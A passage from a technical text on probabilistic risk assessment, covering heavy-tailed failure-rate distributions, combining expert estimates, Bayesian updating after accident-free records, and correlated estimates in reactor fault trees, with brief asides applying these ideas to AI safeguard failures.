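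The NRC's analysts met the same difficulty. They joined two half-lognormals at the median, one for each of the specialist's bounds, and discarded everything above the 99.9th percentile when they calculated the mean. They had compared several shapes and cut-off points, and chose this combination largely because its mean stayed reasonably conservative when error factors were large. Some answers had error factors as high as 1,000. Cutting a lognormal that wide at the 99.9th percentile removes 87% of its mean, so the result depends heavily on the analysts' choice of cut-off.

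Some analysts have looked for a principle for choosing the shape. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, report that the lognormal was chosen for the German database of reactor failures on grounds of maximum entropy, the rule that an analyst should choose the distribution that assumes least beyond what is known. Applied to the logarithm, the rule gives a normal distribution if the analyst knows the mean and variance, a uniform distribution if the analyst knows only that the logarithm lies between two limits, and exponential tails if the analyst knows the median and the average absolute deviation from it. Each of the three shapes in the table is therefore the maximum-entropy distribution for some state of knowledge, so the choice between them depends on what the expert really knows.

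### Evidence from past errors

Another way to choose a tail is to look at how wrong past estimates have been. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared old estimates with later, better values and measured the differences in units of the original standard errors. For example, the electron mass recommended in 1961 was 3.3 standard errors from the value accepted in 1990.

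For physical measurements he used 79 pairs of old and new values for the properties of elementary particles, 185 for the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei and 76 for neutron scattering. He kept only pairs in which the new standard error was at most a quarter of the old one, so that he could treat the new value as the true one, and he dropped errors of more than ten standard errors as blunders. If errors were normal, 5% of the old values would have been off by more than two standard errors, but between 15% and 30% were. About 5% were off by more than four standard errors, some 700 times the share that a normal distribution predicts. The pattern was similar in around 200 pairs of measurements of uranium in soil near a former weapons plant at Fernald, Ohio, where a lawsuit had led the authorities to repeat the measurements.

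Forecasts did worse when Shlyakhter checked the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985, which covered 114 countries, and American energy projections for 1990 made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Forecasters give a low, a middle and a high figure, and he assumed that the low and high figures enclosed 68% of the probability. A larger percentage would have made the forecasters look even more overconfident. The three sets of energy projections had almost the same pattern of errors, although the last looked only three years ahead, because the forecasters narrowed their ranges as 1990 approached.

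In all these sets, the chance of a large error fell off roughly exponentially. Shlyakhter explains this with a model in which errors are normal but the true standard deviation is t times the stated one. The multiple t is never below 1, and larger values become less likely along half of a bell curve whose spread is u. Averaging over t produces a curve with a nearly exponential tail, which falls more slowly when u is larger. A u of 0 means that the stated errors are right. The measurements fitted a u of about 1, and the projections a u of about 3. To cover 95% of outcomes, a range must extend 1.96 stated standard deviations either side of the estimate when u is 0, 3.8 when it is 1, and about 8 when it is 3.

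Shlyakhter reports that a normal curve with a larger standard deviation described the combined physical measurements very poorly. If the same held for failure rates, an analyst who widened a lognormal by raising its error factor from 10 to 90 would stretch the middle of the distribution and still leave the tail too thin.

It is uncertain whether the pattern carries over. Shlyakhter applies it to lognormal quantities in an example about cancer risk from benzene in soil, counting errors in standard deviations of the logarithm, but he says he is assuming that it holds there. Under this assumption, the mean can be infinite. For a given t, the mean is the median times exp(t²σ²/2), which grows with t, while the weight on that t shrinks as exp(−(t − 1)²/2u²). Once σ reaches 1/u, the growth outpaces the shrinkage and the mean over all t is infinite. This happens for any stated error factor above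 5.2 when u is 1, and above 1.7 when u is 3. In the benzene example, the three lognormal inputs together have a σ of about 1.3, so the mean is infinite when u is 1. Shlyakhter avoided the problem by looking at the upper percentiles, which stay finite.

There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern holds so far out. Most of his physical quantities were known closely, and for small errors the ordinary and logarithmic scales are nearly the same. The estimate of the electron's mass was off by 3.3 standard errors, or 45 parts in a million. For a failure rate with an error factor of 10, an error of 3.3 standard deviations is a factor of 100. Engineers would often notice if a component failed 100 times as often as they believed, but noticing a small error in the electron's mass takes better instruments.

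People who state very wide ranges may already have allowed for the unexpected. The NRC's analysts assumed this when they left the widest ranges unchanged. If so, Shlyakhter's u would shrink as σ grows. His slopes also come from the size of errors in both directions, but only errors in which the truth was higher than the estimate raise the mean.

His data show that the stated standard deviation is a poor guide to large errors in the fields he examined. They do not show that the logarithm of a rare accident rate has an exponential tail, but nobody has comparable data for a normal tail either.

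### Averaging experts who disagree

The individual answers of the NRC's panel often differed by several powers of ten. To combine them, the analysts used the geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, converted back), then repeated the calculation with the arithmetic mean. The NRC study found that the choice of mean affected the results more than anything else the analysts varied, including the assumed shape of the distribution and the correction for overconfidence. The table gives the group's mean frequency per reactor per year, after the overconfidence correction, for boiling-water reactors (BWR) and pressurized-water reactors (PWR).

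| Leak above (gallons a minute) | BWR, geometric | BWR, arithmetic | Ratio | PWR, geometric | PWR, arithmetic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5×10⁻⁴ | 1.4×10⁻³ | 2 | 7.3×10⁻³ | 1.0×10⁻² | 1.4 |
| 1,500 | 1.3×10⁻⁴ | 4.1×10⁻⁴ | 3 | 6.4×10⁻⁴ | 3.0×10⁻³ | 5 |
| 5,000 | 2.9×10⁻⁵ | 3.4×10⁻⁴ | 12 | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 7.3×10⁻⁵ | 5 |
| 25,000 | 7.3×10⁻⁶ | 2.6×10⁻⁴ | 36 | 1.6×10⁻⁶ | 9.4×10⁻⁶ | 6 |
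| 100,000 | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 5.5×10⁻⁶ | 4 | 2.0×10⁻⁷ | 2.4×10⁻⁶ | 12 |
| 500,000 | 6.3×10⁻⁹ | 5.6×10⁻⁸ | 9 | 2.9×10⁻⁸ | 1.5×10⁻⁶ | 52 |

One specialist, called Panelist C in the study, accounts for most of the factor of 36. C was worried about a form of cracking in the large recirculation pipes of boiling-water reactors, and expected a pipe that failed this way to go straight to a large break. C's rate for leaks above 25,000 gallons a minute was about 100 times the other estimates, so the arithmetic mean is close to C's estimate divided by the number of panelists.

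For the largest breaks in pressurized-water reactors, Panelist C's medians agreed with everyone else's, but C was much less certain, and the wide ranges produced high means. Panelist A had high medians, and the two of them dominate the arithmetic mean. The overconfidence correction increased their dominance. Before the correction, the ratio in the bottom right-hand corner of the table was 26.

The least certain expert can dominate the arithmetic mean of a group's estimates. Suppose ten experts agree on the median, and nine give an error factor of 10 while one gives 300. The mean is 2.7 times the median for each of the nine and 408 times for the tenth. The arithmetic mean of these ten means is 43 times the median, and nearly all of that comes from the tenth expert. Their geometric mean is 4.4 times the median.

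Brothers defended the geometric mean. In his example, five experts give probabilities close to one in a million and a sixth gives 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is 17.5 in a million, far above what five of the six believe, and the geometric mean is 2.25 in a million. He thought that one opinion should not determine the group's answer. He also thought that the panel's members were not equally expert on every kind of pipe, which weakens the case for weighting them equally. He added that an overestimate costs money because it leads plants to spend resources on the wrong risk. His argument is sound if the aim is to describe what the panel thinks. The NRC's analysts chose the geometric mean partly because it was close to the median of the individual estimates.

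The case for the geometric mean is weaker if the aim is to predict how many accidents will happen. An analyst who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the arithmetic mean as the expected rate, because it equals the mean of an equally weighted mixture of the experts' distributions. Even if an analyst gives C only a 1-in-20 chance of being right about a rate 100 times as high as everyone else's, C's estimate contributes 84% of the expected rate. The geometric mean avoids this by treating C's estimate as just one more opinion about the order of magnitude, but it doesn't estimate the expected rate.

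The operating record helps in choosing between the geometric and arithmetic means only for small leaks. For leaks above 100 gallons a minute, it gave 5.5×10⁻⁴ a year for boiling-water reactors and 3.6×10⁻³ for pressurized-water reactors. The geometric means are 1.2 and 2 times these figures, and the arithmetic means are 2.5 and 2.8 times. Larger leaks, for which the two methods differ most, had never happened. The NRC did not recommend either set of numbers for general use, and left users to choose according to their purpose. When its staff picked a pipe size for a proposed rule change, they considered the whole range of results.

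More years without an accident would not quickly show which method is right. If the arithmetic mean gives the correct frequency of leaks above 25,000 gallons a minute in boiling-water reactors, there would be an average of 0.26 such leaks in 1,000 reactor-years, and a 77% chance of seeing none. If the geometric mean is correct, that chance is 99%.

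## Updating the distribution when few or no events have occurred

A thousand reactor-years without a large leak barely helps in choosing between two averages of a panel's estimates, but the same kind of record can lower the mean of a single wide distribution by a large factor. If most of the mean comes from rates so high that accidents would probably have happened already, even a short accident-free record removes much of their contribution.

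### What an accident-free record removes

For a record without accidents, the Poisson probability is exp(−λT), so the update multiplies the prior weight of each rate by that factor. After ten accident-free years, the multipliers are:

| Rate per year | λT | Weight kept before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |

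When no events occur during an observation time T, updating removes nearly all the weight from rates well above 1/T but very little from rates well below it. The record therefore cannot be used to distinguish between two rates that are both far below 1/T.

In the earlier example of an accident with a median rate of 0.001 a year, an error factor of 10 puts the 95th percentile at 0.01. This is a tenth of 1/T when T is 10 years, so ten accident-free years leave the upper tail mostly intact. The mean falls from 0.0027 to 0.0024, and the share from rates above 0.01 falls from 40% to 34%. With an error factor of 100, the 95th percentile is 0.1, equal to 1/T, and half the mean before the update comes from rates above 2.5 a year. After ten accident-free years, the mean falls from 0.050 to 0.006, and the share from rates above 0.1 falls from 88% to 18%.

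The next table shows both distributions after longer periods without an accident, and the probability under the prior of going that long without one.

| Accident-free years | Mean, error factor 10 | Chance of such a record | Mean, error factor 100 | Chance of such a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0027 | | 0.050 | |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 99.7% | 0.016 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 98% | 0.0059 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 83% | 0.0015 | 72% |
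| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 39% | 0.00030 | 43% |

With an error factor of 100, one year without an accident cuts the mean to a third, even though the analyst was 98% sure there would be none. The drop is large because nearly all of the prior mean came from a small chance of a very high rate, at which there would have been many accidents. This is why the prior mean of 0.050 implied half an accident in ten years, although the analyst also gave a 90% chance to no accident at all. Years without an accident nearly rule out the very high rates and leave the rest of the distribution almost unchanged.

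The upper tail dominates the mean after the update only if T, the length of the accident-free record, is short compared with the inverse of the 95th percentile, which is 100 years at an error factor of 10 and ten years at 100. For very wide distributions this is not enough, because their means come mostly from rates far above the 95th percentile. Half the mean comes from rates above exp(σ²) times the median, so it is better to compare T with the inverse of that rate. This is about 140 years at an error factor of 10 and about five months at 100, and an accident-free record of that length roughly halves the mean.

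The two means are equal after about 100 accident-free years, and then their order reverses. After 1,000 accident-free years, the analyst who chose an error factor of 100 has a mean of 0.0003, a little over half that of the colleague who chose 10. Once the record has removed the upper tail, the wider distribution has the lower mean because it puts more weight on very low rates.

H. W. Lewis (1984) applied this kind of update to reactors, using an approximation to the WASH-1400 result as the prior and the absence of any core melt as the data. The mean probability of a melt fell by a factor of 2 to 4 for reasonable choices of parameters. He meant to illustrate the procedure and did not argue for the lower figure. Lewis (1988) let the estimate fall continuously as experience accumulated, counting only a "core on the floor" as a melt. He found that the probability of having had no melt yet stays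 large for longer than one might guess, because each year without a melt lowers the estimate for the next. The table shows the same effect. At a constant rate of 0.050 a year, the probability of a century without an accident is less than 1%, but under the distribution with that mean and an error factor of 100, it is 72%.

### What happens to the dispute about tail shape

An accident-free record also brings together the means of the three tail shapes that fit the same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. For a median of 0.001 a year and an error factor of 30, ten accident-free years change the means as follows:

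| | Uniform logarithm | Normal logarithm | Exponential tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean before the data | 0.0058 | 0.0085 | infinite |
| Mean after ten accident-free years | 0.0050 | 0.0042 | 0.0035 |

A single accident-free year reduces the infinite mean to 0.008. After ten such years, the three means differ by a factor of only 1.4, and the distribution with the heaviest tail has the lowest mean. Its exponential tails put more weight near the median than the other two shapes do, and that weight remains after the update.

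This works only if the exposure is long enough to test the rates that contribute most to the mean. If the median were 1 in a million years, the same ten years would barely change the lognormal mean, and the exponential-tailed mean would still depend mainly on how far the tail extended before the data cut it off.

### When the lower part of the prior decides

Once the observation time T is much longer than the inverse of the prior median, little of the upper tail remains. The posterior mean then depends on how much of the prior weight lies on rates near 1/T and how much lies on rates far below it.

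The handbook by Atwood, LaChance and colleagues gives the example of a small-break loss-of-coolant accident. The prior is a lognormal with a median of 0.001 per reactor-year and an error factor of 10, and the data are no events in T = 2,102 reactor-years. The record is informative because 1/T is about 0.0005, half the prior median, but it is not surprising, since it had a 25% chance under the prior. The posterior mean is 3.5×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

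Analysts often replace the lognormal with a gamma distribution, because a gamma prior can be updated on paper. Its density is proportional to

λ^(α−1) × exp(−βλ)

with shape α and mean α/β. After n events in exposure T, the posterior is another gamma, with shape α + n and β + T in place of β, so its mean is (α + n)/(β + T). The usual way to choose α and β is to match the lognormal's mean and variance. For this example it gives a posterior mean of 7.6×10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of the lognormal's.

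The table compares four priors that all have the lognormal's mean of 0.0027. The constrained noninformative prior is a gamma with shape 1/2, and the "closest gamma" is a more recent alternative to matching the variance.

| Prior | Shape α | Prior 5th percentile | Prior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, error factor 10 | | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 0.0010 | 3.5×10⁻⁴ |
| Closest gamma | 0.63 | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0014 | 2.7×10⁻⁴ |
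| Constrained noninformative | 0.5 | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 2.2×10⁻⁴ |
| Gamma with the same mean and variance | 0.16 | 1.2×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00015 | 7.6×10⁻⁵ |

The posterior means follow the same order as the priors' 5th percentiles. The matched gamma prior gives a 5% chance that small breaks happen less than once in eight billion reactor-years, which no engineer would claim to know. This hardly affects the prior mean, because such low rates add almost nothing to it. Observing 2,102 reactor-years without a small break then reduces the probability of higher rates, so very low rates make up much of the posterior distribution.

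Matching the variance works poorly because the variance depends on the far upper tail even more than the mean does. For a lognormal, half the average of λ² comes from values above exp(2σ²) times the median. At an error factor of 10, that is 50 times the median, or five times the 95th percentile. The method therefore fits the gamma to rates of about 0.05 a year, which the record then rules out, and this distorts the low rates that remain. The distortion is extreme at an error factor of 100, where the matched gamma has a shape of 0.0004 and ten accident-free years reduce its mean from 0.050 to 0.00004. The same record reduces the lognormal's mean to 0.0059.

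The lognormal result also depends on an assumption about low rates. When an expert gives only a median and an upper bound, the analyst gets the lower bound by assuming that it is the same factor below the median as the upper bound is above it. For a long accident-free record, asking how sure the expert is that the rate exceeds a tenth of the median would be more useful than discussing the upper bound again.

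The calculation also assumes that one rate applied throughout the record. The 2,102 reactor-years come from many reactors, and if the lognormal describes differences between plants, the fleet can have a good record even when a few plants have much higher rates. Exposure from a different design or an earlier period counts fully only if its rate was the same. That assumption is especially hard to justify for a hazard that changes from year to year, as the risks from AI do.

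### A prior worth half an event

Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, wanted a prior for analysts who have a rough idea of the mean and little else. He started from the Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent ignorance. For Poisson data, this prior is uniform in the square root of the rate λ, because the scatter of an estimate on that scale is nearly the same whether the rate is high or low. Its density for λ is proportional to λ^(−1/2). With this prior, the posterior mean after n events in time T is (n + 1/2)/T, as if the analyst had already seen half an event in zero time.

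Atwood then required the prior to have a chosen mean λ₀ and otherwise made it as flat as possible on the square-root scale, as measured by entropy. The resulting density is proportional to λ^(−1/2) × exp(−λ/2λ₀), a gamma distribution with shape 1/2 and mean λ₀. This prior has the same effect on the estimate as observing half an event in 1/(2λ₀) years. For the small-break accident, that is half an event in 188 reactor-years. After 2,102 reactor-years with no events, the posterior mean is 0.5/(188 + 2,102), or 2.2×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

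Atwood's example shows why the constraint on the mean is useful. The high-pressure coolant injection system in a boiling-water reactor is a standby system that pumps water into the reactor vessel when the level is low. Atwood had seven years of data on six ways it could fail on demand or fail to recover. From the pooled data, the probability of system failure was 0.058, with a 90% interval from 0.024 to 0.103. When he analysed each year separately with the Jeffreys prior, every yearly estimate was higher than the pooled one. For a probability of failure on demand, that prior has a mean of one half, so it pulls each estimate upward when a year has few demands. The highest estimate was for 1993, when the plants made only two unplanned demands on the system. With constrained priors centred on the pooled rates, the yearly estimates were close to the overall one, and 1993 was among the lowest.

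The constrained prior uses only the mean of the analyst's distribution, which matters when that distribution is very wide. A lognormal with a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 100 has a mean of 0.050, and a constrained prior with that mean has a median of 0.023. After ten accident-free years, the constrained prior's updated mean is 0.025, four times that of the updated lognormal. Passing on only the mean discards the analyst's belief that the rate is probably about 0.001. Atwood warned that if λ₀ is an estimate from data, the prior should also reflect the uncertainty in λ₀, but his formula leaves this out.

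Gamma priors with shapes much smaller than 1/2 caused an argument decades ago. Apostolakis and Mosleh estimated the frequency of reactor core melts by combining the WASH-1400 results and the views of its critics with 310 reactor-years of American experience, in which the worst event was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. They counted the fire as 0.03 of a core melt and represented the operating experience by a gamma with shape 0.12. Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, pointed out that this gamma has the same form as a record of −0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years. The rest of their evidence was equivalent to one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years, so the −0.88 nearly cancelled the one melt. The most likely frequency fell from 1.5×10⁻⁴ to 1.8×10⁻⁵ a year, close to the original WASH-1400 figure.

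Apostolakis and Mosleh believed their prior was cautious because its mean of 0.001 was ten times the rate suggested by 0.03 melts in 310 years. Easterling was right that the prior lowered the answer, but he used the most likely value, which exaggerates the effect. The mean of the combined distribution fell only from about 3.0×10⁻⁴ to 1.7×10⁻⁴. A prior with a very small shape parameter concentrates weight near zero, which moves the peak much more than the mean.

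### Two programs, two answers

In practice, the choice between a lognormal and a matched gamma may depend on the software. Lin and Johnson (2016), in *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions*, compared the methods of two programs for reactor risk analysis. RISKMAN divides the lognormal into bins, typically a hundred or so, and updates the probability of each. CAFTA converts the lognormal into a gamma with the same mean and variance. Three real components gave very different posterior means:

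| Failure | Prior mean | Error factor | Record | Bins | Matched gamma | Excess of bins over gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby pump does not start | 3.3×10⁻³ per start | 7.7 | 1 in 3,451 starts | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 3.6×10⁻⁴ | 47% |
| Standby pump stops while running | 3.4×10⁻⁵ per hour | 6.1 | 0 in 54,888 hours | 1.2×10⁻⁵ | 6.3×10⁻⁶ | 87% |
| Gas turbine stops while running | 8.5×10⁻³ per hour | 11 | 0 in 493 hours | 1.3×10⁻³ | 2.6×10⁻⁴ | 373% |

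Lin and Johnson attribute the discrepancies to data near the end of the prior's lower tail, where small numerical errors matter most, and recommend that programs warn users when the data and the prior are incompatible. This explanation does not fit the two records without failures. Under the lognormal priors, the probability of seeing no failures was 38% for the pump and 32% for the turbine, so a check for incompatibility would not have triggered a warning. Direct integration of the lognormal reproduces the binned results in both cases, so the error comes from converting the lognormal to a gamma.

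Bins cause a different problem in more extreme cases. Lin and Johnson ran tests on a lognormal with a mean of 10⁻⁵ per hour and an error factor of 10. The table compares their results for records without failures with the values from direct integration.

| Hours without a failure | Chance of such a record | Bins | Matched gamma | Direct integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15% | 9.1×10⁻⁷ | 1.6×10⁻⁷ | 9.0×10⁻⁷ |
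| 10 million | 0.8% | 1.7×10⁻⁷ | 1.6×10⁻⁸ | 1.7×10⁻⁷ |
| 100 million | 0.006% | 3.8×10⁻⁸ | 1.6×10⁻⁹ | 2.6×10⁻⁸ |
| 1 billion | 0.000004% | 3.5×10⁻⁸ | 1.6×10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6×10⁻⁹ |

The binned mean cannot fall below 3.5×10⁻⁸, the value of the lowest bin, and it is already at that value with one or two failures in a billion hours. With no failures in a billion hours, the true mean is about ten times lower than the binned result and about twenty times higher than the gamma result. Lin and Johnson's proposed warning would work for the bins, which fail only when the record is almost impossible under the prior. The gamma result, however, is already too low by a factor of more than five at a million hours, a record that is quite plausible under the prior.

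After CAFTA updates the gamma distribution, it reports a lognormal with the same mean and variance. A record without failures leaves the gamma's shape unchanged, and the shape alone determines the ratio of standard deviation to mean. The reported error factor therefore stays the same however long the record is. In the small-break example, this method would report an error factor of 10 and a 95th percentile of 2.8×10⁻⁴, which is below the posterior mean of 3.5×10⁻⁴ obtained by updating the original lognormal.

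*Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* (Kasperek, 2026) describes a better way to choose the gamma, which the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland has developed for its updates. The method keeps the lognormal's mean and chooses the shape that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities over the original distribution, so it weights rates by their probability, whereas matching the variance weights them by their squares. The best shape always lies between 1/σ² and 2/σ², while the matched shape is 1/(exp(σ²) − 1). At an error factor of 10, 1/σ² gives 0.51, almost the same as Atwood's constrained prior, and the exact minimum is at 0.63.

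Kasperek compared the rule 1/σ² with numerical integration for a wide range of invented priors and records, and found that the two methods gave posterior means within 10% of each other for most realistic combinations. The rule gave higher means when the error factor was large and there had been few events, and lower means when the plant's record strongly contradicted the prior. When he applied the rule to Leibstadt's whole database, mean failure rates fell by 2.5% on average, but 5% of them fell by more than 60% and 5% rose by more than 45%. The plant's estimated core damage frequency rose by 3.7%. Some of these differences came from a separate change in how the plant divides an industry failure rate among sub-components.

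The gamma approximation is less accurate at large error factors, which are rarely found in plant data. Kasperek reports that values above 30 are very rare at Leibstadt. At an error factor of 100, after ten accident-free years, the closest gamma has a mean of 0.014, more than twice the lognormal's 0.0059. An analyst with such a wide prior should integrate the lognormal directly, which takes a few lines in a spreadsheet if the bins extend far enough in both directions.

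### When failures do occur

With little exposure, one observed event multiplies the mean of a lognormal by about exp(σ²), which is 7 at an error factor of 10 and 2,500 at an error factor of 100. In Lin and Johnson's test with one failure in ten hours, the mean rose from 1.0×10⁻⁵ to 6.5×10⁻⁵ with bins and to 7.1×10⁻⁵ with the matched gamma distribution.

Kelly and colleagues examined how much the response to several failures depends on the prior's upper tail. They considered a pump with a mean failure probability of 0.001 and 50 attempts to start it, and compared four priors:

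- The constrained noninformative prior, here in its version for failures on demand, has a 99.9th percentile of about 0.01.
- The logistic-normal prior resembles a lognormal but cannot exceed 1. Kelly and colleagues gave it the same mean and 95th percentile as the constrained prior, and its 99.9th percentile is about 0.03.
- The mixture prior gives a 99% chance that the pump is in good condition and a 1% chance that it is degraded, with a mean failure probability of 0.01.
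- The robust prior puts a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, on the logarithm of the odds of failure. Its 99.9th percentile is practically 1.

If the pump starts all 50 times, the constrained and logistic-normal priors both give a posterior mean of about 0.0009, because 50 successes provide little evidence about a failure probability near 0.001. The posterior means diverge as failures accumulate. If the pump failed 25 times out of 50, the constrained prior would still give a posterior mean of 0.05, a tenth of the observed frequency, because its tail makes high probabilities almost impossible. The data dominate the logistic-normal prior after about three failures and the robust prior after two. The mixture prior instead shifts weight to its degraded state. Ten failures bring its mean to 0.0575, still far below the observed 0.2, because even the degraded state excludes failure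 probabilities that high.

Kelly and colleagues state that all four priors have the same mean, but the robust prior cannot have a mean of 0.001. With the parameters they give, it puts about 8% of its probability on failure probabilities above one half, so its mean is at least 0.04. It therefore responds quickly to failures partly because, before any test, it already gives some probability to the pump being nearly useless.

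## Carrying wide distributions through a fault tree

After choosing a distribution for each basic event, an analyst must combine them to get the distribution of the top event. If the inputs are independent, the mean of an OR gate's output is the sum of the input means, and the mean of an AND gate's output is their product. The product rule fails when several inputs are based on the same uncertain estimate, and both rules can give absurd answers when a wide distribution extends past a probability of 1.

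Risk-analysis programs first reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Smith and Koonce (2015), in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a training course for the NRC, use the example of a plant that has lost outside power and needs one of two diesel generators to run for six hours. Each generator can fail to start, or start and then stop. The plant loses all power if neither generator starts, if both start and then stop, or if one fails to start and the other starts and then stops, which can happen in two ways. Each of these four combinations is a minimal cut set. An AND gate joins the two failures within each cut set, and an OR gate joins the cut sets.

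### Adding at an OR gate

Suppose three unrelated faults can each cause the same accident. The accident rate is the sum of the three rates, so its mean is the sum of their means.

| Fault | Median rate per year | Error factor | Mean rate per year | Share of total mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 3 | 0.00125 | 16% |
| B | 0.0005 | 10 | 0.00133 | 17% |
| C | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.00503 | 66% |
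| Total | | | 0.0076 | |

Fault C has the lowest median, a tenth of A's, but contributes 66% of the mean accident rate. An engineer who ranks the faults by median would start with A, although eliminating A would lower the mean by only 16%. The analyst's distribution for C still gives a 79% chance that C's true rate is below A's median.

The total also depends heavily on C's error factor, which is probably the hardest of the three to justify. Studying A and B carefully would not make up for guessing it. With an error factor of 30 instead of 100, C's mean falls to 0.00085 and the total to 0.0034, less than half the earlier figure.

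Dependence between inputs changes the spread of their sum but not its mean. Smith and Koonce combined ten inputs at an OR gate, each with a mean probability of about 0.01. When they drew the ten values separately, high and low draws partly cancelled, and the 90% range for the top event ran from 0.058 to 0.14. When all ten inputs used the same draw, the range ran from 0.0058 to 0.27. The exact means, 0.099 for separate draws and 0.095 for a shared one, differ slightly because an OR gate's probability is a little less than the sum of its inputs. The simulated mean for the shared case, 0.11, is too high, probably because the run was short.

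### Multiplying at an AND gate

At an AND gate with independent inputs, the medians multiply, the means multiply and the σ² values add. If k lognormal inputs all have the same error factor, the product has an error factor of EF^√k. For inputs with an error factor of 10:

| Number of inputs | Error factor of product | Mean ÷ median | Tail share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 2 | 26 | 7.1 | 63% |
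| 4 | 100 | 50 | 88% |
| 6 | 280 | 360 | 96% |

Take an accident that requires six independent failures, each with a median probability of 0.1 and an error factor of 10. The accident's median probability is 1 in a million and its 95th percentile is 280 in a million. Its mean is about 360 in a million, above the analyst's 90% range. The ratio of mean to median is about 2.7 for each failure, and the six ratios multiply to about 360.

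Breaking a problem into steps can hide how wide the final distribution is. Someone who assigns an error factor of 10 to each of six steps may consider each an ordinary engineering judgement, but would probably hesitate to assign an error factor of 280 to the accident itself. Even six steps with an error factor of 3 give a product with an error factor of 15, at which the upper tail supplies half the mean.

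The effect of a wider input distribution on the mean result depends on what the analyst holds fixed. SAPHIRE, the NRC's program for risk models, defines a lognormal by its mean and error factor. The mean of a product of independent inputs is the product of their means, so raising an input's error factor in SAPHIRE widens the result's distribution without changing its mean. The error factor is therefore unimportant to a reader who needs only the mean, provided the inputs are independent and their means are well supported. If two inputs in the same cut set share an estimate, a larger error factor raises the mean.

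### Components that share one estimate

Two pumps of the same type usually have the same failure probability in a risk model, because the analyst estimates it from the combined record of similar pumps. Even if one pump's failure has no effect on the other, an estimate that is too low for one is too low for both. Analysts call this dependence between the estimates the state-of-knowledge correlation, which George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described in 1981.

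Write X for the unknown failure probability. If the pumps share it, the probability that both fail is X², and the mean of X² is

E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

where E(X) is the mean and Var(X) the variance. An analyst who multiplies the two means gets only E(X)² and omits the variance, which for a wide distribution is much larger. For a lognormal, the mean of X² is median² × exp(2σ²), while the square of the mean is median² × exp(σ²). Sharing therefore multiplies the joint mean by exp(σ²). The table shows the result for two components, each with a median failure probability of 0.001.

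| Error factor | Mean, one component | Joint mean, separate estimates | Joint mean, shared estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00125 | 1.6×10⁻⁶ | 2.4×10⁻⁶ | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 7.1×10⁻⁶ | 5.0×10⁻⁵ | 7 |
| 30 | 0.0085 | 7.2×10⁻⁵ | 5.2×10⁻³ | 72 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 2.5×10⁻³ | 6.4 | 2,500 |

The last row is impossible, since a probability cannot be 6.4. The row above it is also suspicious. At an error factor of 30, the chance that both components fail is 0.0052 and the chance that a particular one fails is 0.0085, so once the first has failed, the second has a 61% chance of failing. By this calculation, the backup is nearly useless. Some of the increase from 0.85% to 61% is reasonable, because a failure is evidence that the true probability is high, and an analyst who is very unsure of that probability should raise the estimate sharply after seeing one. But much of the increase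 comes from values of X above 1, which no probability can take.

When n redundant components share an estimate, the ratio of the mean probability that they all fail to the mean calculated with independent estimates is exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2). For three components, this ratio is 3.8 at an error factor of 3 and about 360 at an error factor of 10. Adding more identical backups therefore reduces the mean by much less than it would if the estimates were independent.

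Sharing estimates can also change which cut set matters most. In the generator example, suppose both generators use the same two estimates. The probability of failing to start has a median of 0.003 and an error factor of 3, and the probability of stopping within six hours has a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 10.

| Way of losing both generators | Mean, separate estimates | Mean, shared estimates |
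|---|---|---|
| Neither starts | 1.4×10⁻⁵ | 2.2×10⁻⁵ |
| One does not start, the other stops | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 2.0×10⁻⁵ |
| Both start and then stop | 0.7×10⁻⁵ | 5.0×10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 4.1×10⁻⁵ | 9.2×10⁻⁵ |

The total more than doubles. The case in which both generators stop while running goes from the smallest contribution to the largest, because its estimate has the wider distribution. The mixed case does not change, since it combines two different estimates. An engineer who used the left-hand column to decide what to improve would put running failures last.

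Real components usually lie between the two columns. Smith and Koonce treat this as a choice between two models. If the analyst assumes that the generators differ, each must be estimated from its own few failures, which leaves more uncertainty. If the analyst assumes they are the same, the data can be pooled into one tighter estimate, but that estimate applies to both. When the logarithms of the two failure probabilities have a correlation ρ, the joint mean is exp(ρσ²) times its value under independence. Even a correlation of one half multiplies it by 2.7 at an error factor of 10 and by 8.5 at 30. The same calculation applies to any chain of judgements that rest on one opinion, such as estimates of the chances that several safeguards on an AI system all fail.

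### How much it matters in reactor studies

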